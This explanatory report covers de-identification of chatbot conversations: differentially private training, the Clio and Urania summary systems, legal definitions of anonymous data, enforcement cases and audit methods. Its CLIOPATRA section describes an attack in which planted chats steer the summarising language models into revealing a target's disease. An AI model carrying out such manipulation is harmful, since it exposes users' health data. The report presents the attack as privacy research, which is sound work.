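*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained this way from scratch. The model learned from the same 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text as an earlier Google model. Google cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words, and used about 518,000 of them in each of 100,000 batches. The noise had a spread of only 0.61 times the largest contribution that one sequence could make. This small amount of noise can still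 hide a sequence's contribution because 13 trillion tokens make nearly 13 billion sequences, so each one would have entered only about four of the batches.

The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. This δ is about one in nine billion, which is no smaller than one divided by the number of sequences. A method with that δ could publish one of the sequences in full and still meet the guarantee. The kind of noise Google used doesn't fail in that way, so the problem is more with the stated δ than with the model.

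### What VaultGemma lost

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

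In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say the model performs about as well as ordinary models did five years earlier. The gap comes from both the privacy protection and Google's use of an older recipe than Gemma 3's.

The large loss in general knowledge is expected, because the noise added in training obscures information that appears in only a few sequences, whether it is a fact about the world or somebody's private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar loss in text the models generated. On scientific topics, VaultGemma's average score for factual accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2.

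### One passage or one person?

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. Sinha and McKenna say the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Google also counted repeated copies of a sequence as separate records, although its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times.

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi got a different result in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using about 14,500 passages that each occurred at least five times in the public Pile collection. Given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model that Google built in a similar way. The researchers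 couldn't check whether these passages were in VaultGemma's training data. Even if they were, the result wouldn't contradict Google's guarantee, which is weak for text that occurs many times, such as the nurse's signature at the end of fifty letters.

Under the definition, the protection weakens with each additional sequence about the same person. If two sequences are about the nurse, removing the first changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, and removing the second changes it by at most e^ε again, for a combined factor of at most e^(2ε). For *k* sequences, ε therefore becomes *k* times as large. The allowance δ grows even faster, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), because each further removal also multiplies the earlier allowances by e^ε.

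| Sequences about the nurse | Combined ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Combined δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 1 in 9 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 10 | 20 | Over 99.9999% | 1 in 120 |
| 13 | 26 | No limit | Over 1 |

Once δ exceeds 1, the inequality holds for any method, including one that prints her letters. With VaultGemma's figures, this happens at 13 sequences, or about 10,000 words. The rule is pessimistic, so a more careful calculation would give a better figure for the same group. But 13 sequences is not much for a regular user, given the median of 75 conversations in Zaman and Hoque's study.

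The remedy is to protect the whole person by requiring the inequality to hold when D and D′ differ by everything one user wrote. The training program then has to combine all of the nurse's chats before clipping their contribution. Sinha and McKenna say this would be the better choice where data clearly maps to users, as chats do.

Treating the nurse's chats as one unit conflicts with de-linking, because the program needs something that marks them as coming from the same person. A shared label of that kind exposed AOL's users. A provider could avoid the conflict by limiting how many chats it takes from each account before it cuts the link. If it took at most ten per account and trained with ε = 0.1 per chat, each user would have a combined ε of 1. That guarantee still wouldn't cover what the nurse's sister writes about her, or a copy of the letter that her manager pastes into his own chat.

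### Has any provider trained on chats this way?

No public evidence suggests that a company has trained a frontier model with differential privacy. When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained this way. Researchers were still using it as their example a year later, which suggests that nobody had released a much larger one.

In the statements quoted earlier, no provider promises to use differential privacy when training on ordinary chats. Google comes closest, but its notice about connected apps mentions differential privacy only as one possible technique and gives no ε, δ or privacy unit.

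A provider could train a model on public text in the usual way and use clipping and noise only when tuning it on chats. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that this gives a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details from the web. That is a good objection for people whose details are online, but it matters less for the nurse, as long as her chats are used only for tuning. Tuning with clipping and noise also greatly reduced extraction in the court-case study by Lukas and colleagues.

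Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* explains that Google has released the software it used for VaultGemma, so tools for differentially private training are available. The likely obstacles to using them are the extra computing power required and the model's loss of ability, especially on the rare requests that make real chats valuable.

Even a perfect guarantee for the model would say nothing about the copy of the nurse's letter in the training set.

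### Clio: publishing summaries instead of chats

Often a provider only wants to know what people use its chatbot for, and it can release summaries for that purpose. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in a sentence or two. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Clio then groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Another model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that fail.

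The nurse's letter might end up in a cluster about improving workplace letters, with no mention of the cello. Anthropic says on a help page that each insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users", but the Clio paper gives no minimum cluster size.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original chats contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the answers about individual chats and none of the cluster descriptions. A Claude model did the grading, and it was right on 98% of a set of 1,237 examples. But the team had made many of the private examples by inserting invented details into descriptions, and these may be easier to spot than real leaks. The standard for passing was also fairly low, since a description could pass if it narrowed the possible people down to a few thousand.

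The test measures how often one model finds a problem in another's output, so like tests of masking, it yields an error rate. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to rich descriptions like Clio's. The protection applies only to Clio's output, and a small number of authorised staff can open the individual conversations behind a cluster for safety work.

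### What outsiders could get from the summaries

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and had let three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations each. The groups were teams from Stanford, Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They saw only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic has since published.

Before publication, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify a user. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in its description. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

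The appendix also mentions that percentages can reveal a suppressed count, which better wording wouldn't fix. If a cluster has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, the one remaining conversation must be in the suppressed "high" category. Anthropic doesn't count this as a harm unless it exposes someone. Differentially private counts would prevent this exact subtraction because every figure would include noise.

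Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) describe a more active attack in *CLIOPATRA*. The attacker knows a few facts about someone and wants to learn which disease she told the chatbot about. He submits chats of his own that resemble hers, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster, and words them to make the models include her details in the cluster's description.

The team tried this on its own copy of Clio, using 1,000 real chats from the WildChat collection and 100 invented medical chats as targets. With Claude models, an attacker who knew the person's age, gender and one symptom got the disease right in 39% of cases. A model that guessed from those three facts alone was right in 22%. When the attacker named a disease only if a description revealed one, it named one for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time.

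The attack worked less well in larger datasets, where planted chats were less likely to share a cluster with the target. With five known symptoms, the cautious attacker succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even 2% is a serious failure for a system meant to expose no one. These experiments left out Clio's final grading step, but when the team tested that step separately, it missed major leaks.

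Anthropic considers planted chats possible but impractical, because it samples conversations at random and doesn't announce the period a study covers until afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already submit huge numbers of chats. Random sampling seems a strong defence. If Anthropic sampled one chat in 1,000, an attacker would have to submit about 50,000 to get 50 into the study, and the target chat would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. But this defence depends on how Anthropic runs each study, and a provider that analysed every chat wouldn't have it.

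### Summaries with a proof

Liu and colleagues developed Urania at Google as a differentially private counterpart to Clio. Kairouz also worked on it, so he had an interest in showing Clio's weaknesses. Urania finds cluster centres with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to a second model, which writes the cluster's description without seeing any chats.

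The proof therefore doesn't depend on a model following its instructions. A planted chat that tricked the first model could change only the few keywords taken from that chat. The second model never receives the nurse's name, so it could reveal the name only by coincidence.

Stronger privacy settings leave less detail in Urania's summaries. At the loosest setting Liu and colleagues tested, the summaries included 72% of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio. That share fell to 8% at the strictest setting, where the number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting was not very strict, because the privacy budgets for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list add up to an ε of about 5, which lets an attacker go from even odds to 99.3% certainty.

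Larger datasets make much stronger guarantees practical. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million real Gemini conversations about making and editing images, and reports a total ε of at most 0.04 for all its statistics together. If a single count used all of that ε, the noise would typically be about 25 conversations. That would make the count for a cluster of 20 useless, but it is only about 1% of the average cluster in this study, which had about 2,600 conversations.

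Urania protects one conversation at a time, and Liu and colleagues call protecting all of a user's conversations together an open problem. Because ε adds up across conversations, a smaller ε for each one gives better protection to people with many. Someone with 25 conversations would have a combined ε of about 1 in the Gemini study, but 125 with the strictest setting from the earlier tests, which is too high to give meaningful protection.

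Google's work is now one of several examples. *SHIP* (2026) compares five ways of summarising data with strict differential privacy, including Urania. It leaves out other tools because most of them don't protect the data at every step.

### Proving which program ran

Someone still has to hold the raw chats to compute a private summary, and users have to trust that the company runs the program it describes. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* presents a system meant to reduce the need for that trust. It uses trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a chip that keep even the machine's operator from reading the data inside. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running.

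*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. A key service running in protected hardware releases the decryption key only to a program on the list. Inside a sealed environment, a language model sorts each text into categories, and the system releases only noisy counts. Google has published the code, so outsiders can check that the attested program does what Google says.

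Tandon (2026) illustrated this with voice transcripts in a talk on the system, also called *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*. In the slides, published by the computing association USENIX, the system releases common categories such as reminders and business meetings but withholds a transcript about meeting an alien. The guarantee for discovering categories is ε = 1 per user, so it covers everything one person contributes to that step.

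Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes another Google method, which relies more on cryptography. Google combines encrypted contributions so that it can obtain only the total, and uses protected hardware as a second layer. This suits sums and counts, but a language model must first read a chat to produce something to count.

An attestation shows which program ran on the data it received, but it can't rule out that the program has mistakes, that the chip has a flaw, or that the company kept another copy of the data.

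| System | ε | What one unit is | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | What the guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 2 | A sequence of 1,024 tokens | 88% | Details that recur in several sequences |
| Urania, strictest test | About 5 | A conversation | 99.3% | A user's other conversations |
| Urania, Gemini image study | 0.04 | A conversation | 51% | Heavy users, though less than in the other two |
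| Provably private insights | 1, for finding categories | A user | 73% | Flaws in the hardware; copies kept elsewhere |
| Clio | None | None | No proven limit | Anything its filters miss |

The last gap matters most for chatbots. Google designed its sealed system especially for data on people's own devices, which can encrypt a transcript before sending it to the company. An ordinary chatbot needs the nurse's letter in unencrypted form to improve it, and the provider then usually stores the letter in a log. Even if the provider ran all its later analysis in sealed hardware, with a small ε for every user, an employee with access to the log could still open the letter.

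## Do the claims meet the legal definitions?

Most privacy laws define de-identified or anonymous data by whether somebody could link it to a person with reasonable effort. Privacy laws don't require a mathematical guarantee like the one differential privacy offers. Data that meets the definition is exempt from most or all of the rules, so users have no legal right to see de-identified chats that qualify or to have them deleted. If a provider's chats don't qualify, the provider isn't necessarily breaking the law, but it has to handle them like any other personal data.

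### A promise written for American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out a three-part test in a 2012 privacy report. Data is not "reasonably linkable" to a person or device if the company takes reasonable steps to de-identify it, promises publicly not to re-identify it, and forbids recipients by contract from trying. California later wrote much the same test into its privacy law, which defines deidentified data as information that nobody can reasonably link to a particular consumer or use to infer something about one. The company must also take reasonable precautions, make the same public promise and bind recipients by contract.

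The California law requires a business to commit to "maintain and use the information in deidentified form and not to attempt to reidentify" it. OpenAI promises to "maintain and use de-identified information in de-identified form" and rules out re-identification in almost the same words as the law, so its lawyers almost certainly wrote the sentence with such laws in mind. OpenAI's European policy includes the same sentence, although EU law gives such a promise no special role.

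The promise alone doesn't meet either test. A company could promise never to re-identify a log that still contained every user's name, and the log would remain personal data. The company also needs contracts with everyone who receives the data. OpenAI may well have them, but its policy doesn't mention any.

The exceptions to these promises also affect whether they meet the legal definition. California lets a business try to re-identify its own data only to check whether its de-identification works. OpenAI makes an exception only for what the law requires, so its promise, read literally, rules out this test, which could show whether its data qualifies. Anthropic makes an exception for anything the law permits, which allows the test but also much else, so it is doubtful whether its promise is the commitment California requires.

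The condition about the data itself is the hardest to meet. Cutting the account link and masking names is probably enough for a chat that asks for a pancake recipe, but probably not for the hypothetical nurse's letter, because someone could still identify her from her town, her twin and her cello. Neither American definition specifies how many such letters a log can contain and still count as de-identified.

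A provider that keeps the original log can also link a masked chat back to its author by searching the log for a sentence from the chat. The FTC tolerated this to some extent in its report, since it expected companies that hold both identifiable and de-identified versions of the data to store them separately. A provider that keeps its training staff out of the account logs therefore has a better case for meeting the legal definition in the United States than in Europe.

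In July 2024 FTC staff repeated an old warning that hashing doesn't make data anonymous, as some companies had claimed. Hashing turns an identifier such as an email address into a scrambled code. The same address always produces the same code, so the code can still be used to track one person. If a provider replaced account names with hashed email addresses, each user's chats would still be linked to that user.

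### The health-data rule

American hospitals, insurers and their contractors have two ways to de-identify patient records. They can remove 18 listed types of identifier, as long as they don't actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or they can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is "very small", given who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain.

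Consumer chatbots normally fall outside this rule, but the list is a useful standard for comparison because it is much stricter than masking names and phone numbers. It includes every date more exact than a year and nearly every place smaller than a state, so a masked letter that still names the nurse's town would fail.

Removing the town would make the nurse much harder to identify. In a state of 10 million people, the shares assumed earlier would give about 15 nurses who are twins and play the cello, compared with less than one in the town. But the list doesn't mention jobs, siblings or instruments, and its catch-all covers only characteristics that are unique by themselves. A hospital could delete everything on the list and still leave about 15 candidates, few enough for somebody to check one by one.

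Under the expert route, an expert could catch this because they have to consider the details in combination. But this route is expensive, and it suits a table with 20 columns better than a million conversations on every subject. An expert could review the masking method and a sample of chats, but couldn't read every chat.

### Anonymous for whom?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information at all, so the definition matters more there. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, whether data is anonymous depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, by the company or by another person, given the cost, time and available technology. The recital left unclear whose means matter, a long dispute that the EU's highest court largely settled in September 2025.

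The case began when a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, collapsed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. Their complaints went to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions use data.

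The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to its press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could match codes to names, but might not be personal data for Deloitte. According to the full text, available on the legal database Lexploria, that would require Deloitte to be unable to undo the coding or to identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information. The court was interpreting the law for EU institutions, but noted that this law defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

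The court also held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it, so no further analysis is needed to show that the nurse's complaints about night shifts relate to her. It also held that the SRB had to tell people which outside parties would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data when the SRB collected them. A provider therefore can't omit outside recipients from its European privacy notice just because they will see only masked text.

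Applied to the nurse's masked letter, the ruling and the guidelines that the EDPB drafted after it give different answers for different holders.

| Who holds the masked letter | Likely status in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Provider that still has her original chat | Personal data | One search leads to her account |
| Provider that has deleted the chat and her account | Uncertain | The text may still lead to her through the web |
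| Contractor who rates answers for the provider | Personal data if it is for the provider | The contractor works on the provider's instructions |
| Independent research group | Possibly anonymous | Only the means the group could reasonably use count |
| Anyone, after publication | Personal data if a skilled journalist could find her | Publication puts the text within everyone's reach |

The row about contractors follows from a rule that companies can't avoid the law by outsourcing. In the board's example, an online shop sends excerpts from customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the shop can identify the customers, the excerpts are personal data for the agency too, even if the agency could never identify anyone. By that reasoning, European users' chats aren't anonymous just because OpenAI's contractors don't know the usernames.

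If a company is reasonably likely to give data to a third party and can't rule out that the third party could identify people from it, the data counts as personal for both of them.

### One traceable chat in a million

The EDPB's draft refines the three tests of its 2014 predecessor (singling out, linking and inferring). Data that passes all three is safely anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the company has to look further. Chats will usually need this further assessment, because almost any text longer than a few words is unique and so fails the singling-out test. The company then has to assess whether anyone could realistically use the unique text to identify a person.

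For a dataset to count as anonymous, the likelihood of re-identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for *everyone* in it. If a dataset mixes anonymous records with identifiable ones and the company doesn't handle them separately, the whole dataset counts as personal data. If only one masked chat in 100,000 could be traced to its author, a training set of 10 million chats would contain about 100 identifiable people, and the GDPR would apply to all 10 million chats.

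This standard is hard to meet for free text. A provider could meet it by first separating out the traceable chats, but it would have to find them, and masking tools work worst on the unusual details that make people traceable.

One example in the draft seems to soften the rule. Someone uses a staff dataset to infer employees' salaries and gets one right, but can't tell which. The board doesn't count this as identification because the result is too unreliable to act on. The same might be true of an attacker whose guesses about chats were mostly wrong. But the example doesn't cover an attacker who can tell good guesses from bad ones, and Wen and Li found that newer models' high-confidence guesses were right about nine times in ten or better, at least for the fairly well-known people in their test.

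The board also gives contracts less weight than American regulators do. A legal ban on re-identification can make an attack unlikely enough to ignore, unless there is concrete evidence that people break the ban. A contractual ban can only supplement technical measures, because the parties may revise or disregard it. The same must be true of a promise in a privacy policy, which a company can change on its own.

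The board also cautions against relying on a "lack of motivation" to re-identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because people sometimes identify others by accident. For example, a contractor who rates chats may recognise a neighbour without wanting to know who wrote them.

Under the draft, companies also shouldn't describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. OpenAI told a US court in 2025 that its de-identification alone could not guarantee anonymity. If that also holds for its European users' chats, the board would tell OpenAI to rewrite the de-identification sentence in its European policy.

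### Can a trained model be anonymous?

European regulators have disagreed about whether a language model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that it doesn't. The authority reasoned that a model stores numerical relationships between fragments of words, and that no fragment is information about a particular person. Storing a model would then fall outside the GDPR, even if the company had trained it unlawfully. People would have rights over what they type into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model itself.

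Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB for a common position that September. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) followed in December and concluded that no single answer applies to every model. The board accepted that models don't usually contain records that someone could isolate, but said training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in a recoverable form. Information can relate to a person even when it is encoded.

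Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone with direct access to the model could extract personal data about them, or that such data would come out in answer to a question, whether or not the questioner was looking for it. The assessment must cover all the means reasonably likely to be used. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for personal data helps prevent such answers, but doesn't stop someone who has a copy of the model from extracting the data.

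The evidence on memorisation supports the board's position over Hamburg's. GPT-2 reproduced a private person's name, address and phone number, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a model never holds such information. Hamburg's position is stronger for ordinary chats, because a letter that appears once in a huge training set is probably impossible to extract in practice. The opinion allows a provider to argue this.

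But the provider has to prove its claim. The board wants regulators to examine how a company chose and filtered its training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and who tested the model, how and with what results. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. A company that can't document its claim may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

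The amount of testing needed depends on who can use the model. Regulators may expect less for a model that only employees can use than for one open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods. On that basis, a public chatbot trained on private conversations needs some of the strongest evidence, but none of the provider statements quoted earlier includes results of extraction tests on users' chats.

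Companies have a strong reason to want their models to count as anonymous. If a provider trains a model unlawfully but then shows that the finished model is anonymous, the board considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so the original violation shouldn't affect the model's later use. If personal data remains in the model, the violation may make running it unlawful too.

California's position is closer to the board's than to Hamburg's. Since 2025, its law has listed "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information" as a format in which personal information can exist. A provider can't avoid the law just by saying that a model isn't a database, but a user would still have to show that the model can output something about her. The FTC's test and the health-data rule contain nothing specific to models.

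### The motivated intruder

Britain kept the GDPR's definition after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has turned it into a practical test for companies. Data isn't anonymous if a "motivated intruder" with no prior knowledge would probably succeed in identifying somebody in it. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask around, but doesn't resort to hacking or burglary.

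This test assumes the intruder is motivated, which avoids the argument about whether anybody would bother. Its weak point is the idea of ordinary competence. The description of the intruder has hardly changed since the regulator first used the test in 2012, but a person without special skills can now do far more. In 2012, he had to read the chats himself and search for each clue. Today he can give the chats to an AI agent, which requires no expertise and no break-in.

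To test a masked log, a company would give the intruder the text and see whom he could name. The nurse's letter might well fail this test. For a trained model, he could only question the chatbot, and on present evidence he would probably learn nothing about her. Britain also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the company responsible for it, though people who test the protection have a defence. The law may restrain a British contractor, but it won't do much to stop a stranger abroad who has found a leaked file.

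### A standard that rises as attacks get cheaper

Nearly all these tests depend on how much effort identification takes. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a means of identification doesn't count if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, for instance because it would require "disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and labour". For years, identifying most people who wrote online without giving their names took that much effort. An agent can now search for an author for about a dollar, which removes much of the labour.

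The same masked text can therefore change from anonymous to personal data without being altered. Under the EDPB's draft, anonymous data becomes personal again when the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and the company that holds it is responsible for what it does with it. The board expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of attacks further, and it tells companies to allow for "reasonably foreseeable technological developments" when they assess the risk.

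This is difficult for companies that store de-identified chats for a long time. Anthropic may keep them for up to five years, and OpenAI gives no limit. A chat that a company masks in 2026 and keeps until 2031 has to resist re-identification by the agents available in 2031. The board recommends that companies reassess the risk periodically, but only as good practice.

There are good reasons not to conclude too much from this. A cheap attempt at re-identification can still fail, for example because the web page an agent would need doesn't exist. The board expects cost to matter mainly where the additional information is hard to locate or scattered among different holders. Many chats contain so little about their authors that no likely improvement in agents would change the chats' legal status.

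Masking tools improve as well, and a provider can run a better one over its old chats, but not over copies it has already given to others. A provider could also restrict what recipients do with the text. Blocking downloads would not be enough, since a person who can read a chat can type its details into a search engine. The restrictions would have to keep readers from combining the chats with outside information, which is difficult to enforce when readers have their own phones.

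The list in the American health rule is the exception, because it doesn't depend on how much effort re-identification takes. A hospital that removes the 18 listed types of identifier meets the standard today just as it would have twenty years ago, unless it actually knows that someone is still identifiable. The list is therefore easy to follow, but it can fall behind the technology. Experts who use the rule's other route have long addressed this problem by giving some of their findings an expiry date. A provider could likewise state that a set of chats is de-identified until a given year, after which it will test the data again or delete it. None of the provider statements quoted earlier does this.

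### What is still changing in Europe

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026. The consultation ends on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version will replace the 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The text could still change before then. Companies that judged data to be anonymous under the old opinion don't have to reassess it, but the board encourages them to check the re-identification risk from time to time.

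A more far-reaching change seems to have failed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that included a new paragraph in the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission said it was taking account of the SRB ruling, but the paragraph went further than the court. If a company couldn't itself identify the people in its data, the data would not have counted as personal for that company merely because a later recipient could identify them.

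The EDPB and the EDPS criticised the new definition of personal data in February 2026 (Kaufmann, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*). A draft from the member states dropped it later that month. In July, Marina Kaljurand, who was drafting the European Parliament's position, also said the existing definition shouldn't change (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

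The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The Council still has to negotiate the final law with the Parliament, but the new paragraph is unlikely to return because both the member states and the Parliament's drafter oppose it.

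The Commission's version would have helped companies that receive masked chats more than the providers that supply them. A research firm with no access to accounts could have argued more easily that the GDPR didn't apply to it. OpenAI or Google would have gained little for chats whose originals they still hold, because they can identify the users.

### Who has been caught?

Regulators have punished several companies for calling data anonymous when it wasn't. The case most comparable to chat logs involved Avast, a Czech antivirus company that sold its users' browsing histories through a subsidiary. Avast had told users it would share the data only in anonymous and aggregate form. The FTC alleged that the records included a unique identifier for each browser, the pages visited and the exact times. Avast agreed in 2024 to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data for advertising. The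 Czech regulator separately fined it 351 million crowns (about €14 million) after finding that the supposedly anonymous histories were only pseudonymised.

France's regulator similarly decided that year that patient data collected by Cegedim Santé, which supplies software to doctors, was pseudonymised rather than anonymous, and fined the company €800,000. The records had no names, but the company gave each patient of a given doctor a lasting code, so a reader could follow one person's illnesses and prescriptions over time.

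In the United States, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC charges that it had shared users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. BetterHelp had hashed the email addresses it sent to Facebook, but the FTC alleged that it knew Facebook could match the hashed addresses to Facebook users and sent them for that purpose.

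All three companies had attached a lasting code to each person. These cases are a clear warning to any provider that keeps the same label across a user's conversations. They are less useful for chats that have no label and identify their author only through what she wrote, which is a harder case to prove.

No regulator appears to have ruled on whether a major chatbot provider's de-identification of chats meets the legal definition. The South Korean decision against Scatter Lab comes closest, but that company had barely tried to remove identifying details. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for reasons that included its legal basis for training on personal data and its failure to explain what it was doing. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The dispute did not involve a claim that chats were anonymous.

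If the FTC found such a claim deceptive, the provider might have to delete its model. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about face recognition and deleting their pictures. The company had to delete the pictures and the face-recognition models it had built with them. A similar order against a large provider would cost far more than any of these fines.

A regulator would first need a reason to investigate. In Avast's case, buyers held copies of the data, and the scandal broke in 2020 after journalists obtained leaked documents. AI providers mostly keep de-identified chats to themselves, so a false claim about those chats could go unnoticed for much longer.

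## What could an outside audit verify?

Outsiders can't check a provider's de-identification claims because only the provider has both the original chats and the treated copies. An auditor with access to both could test much of what providers promise. Each of the four kinds of claim needs its own test, and passing one reveals little about the others.

| Claim | Test | Access the auditor needs | What a pass would show |
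|---|---|---|---|
| Account link cut | Trace every copy of some chats, then try to match de-linked chats to accounts | Databases, key records, staff permissions | On that date, people with that access could rarely restore the link |
| Identifiers masked | Mark identifiers in a random sample by hand and count the survivors | Original and masked text | The share of identifiers that the tool removes, by language and topic |
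| Nobody could identify the author | Pay intruders to try | Masked chats whose authors have agreed | An upper limit on how often such intruders succeed |
| Model reveals nothing | Plant artificial records and look for traces of them in the model | Some control over the training data, and the model's probabilities | The attacks tried found little |

### Following a chat through the company

An auditor could pick a few dozen chats and find every copy of each one in the log, the backups, the files for human raters and the training set. The auditor would then note what is stored with each copy, such as an account number, an exact time or a code shared with the user's other chats. This could settle questions that the companies' statements leave open, such as whether Anthropic keeps a code linking training copies to the original chats so that it can leave deleted chats out of future training.

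It is harder to confirm that a provider has destroyed a key. A deletion record shows that somebody deleted one copy, but an engineer may have made another. The evidence is better if the key never left a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses keys without revealing them. The auditor can also restore an old backup and look for the key there, but even a thorough search can't prove that no copy survives.

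The auditor would then try to match de-linked chats to accounts. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* provides a design for this test, measuring both how many known users the attack identifies and how many strangers it wrongly accepts as known users. The study could check the attack's guesses because its datasets had user labels. A provider that has really cut the link has no such labels, so the auditor would have to open accounts and record what is entered into them, or recruit users who keep copies of their own chats.

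An auditor could run the attack twice, first with the permissions of an ordinary employee on the training team, then with everything the company holds. If only the second attempt succeeds, users' privacy depends on the company's access rules. American regulators might accept that, since they have tolerated separate storage, but in Europe the chats would probably still be personal data. The company could also change its access rules after the audit, so a lasting check would need a record, which staff can't edit, of every search that combines de-linked chats with accounts.

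### Counting what the masking missed

To measure recall, people have to read original chats, mark the identifiers and check how many remain in the masked copies. They need a random sample of real chats, because OpenAI took its published scores for Privacy Filter from benchmarks and warns that performance may vary across languages, scripts and naming conventions.

A de-identification tool's overall recall, the share of identifiers it finds, could hide poor performance in some languages or on some topics. Suppose 95% of identifiers are in English chats, where the tool finds 99% of them, and 5% are in other languages, where it finds 60%. Overall recall is 97%, but the tool misses 40% of the identifiers in the other languages. The auditor should therefore report recall separately by language and topic.

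An auditor would need a sample of about 750 identifiers to measure a masking tool's recall, the share of identifiers it masks, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, if recall is about 98%. Measuring recall that precisely for every combination of 20 languages and five topics would take about 75,000 identifiers, or about 8,400 with a margin of three points. The true requirements are higher because masking tools often miss several identifiers in the same chat.

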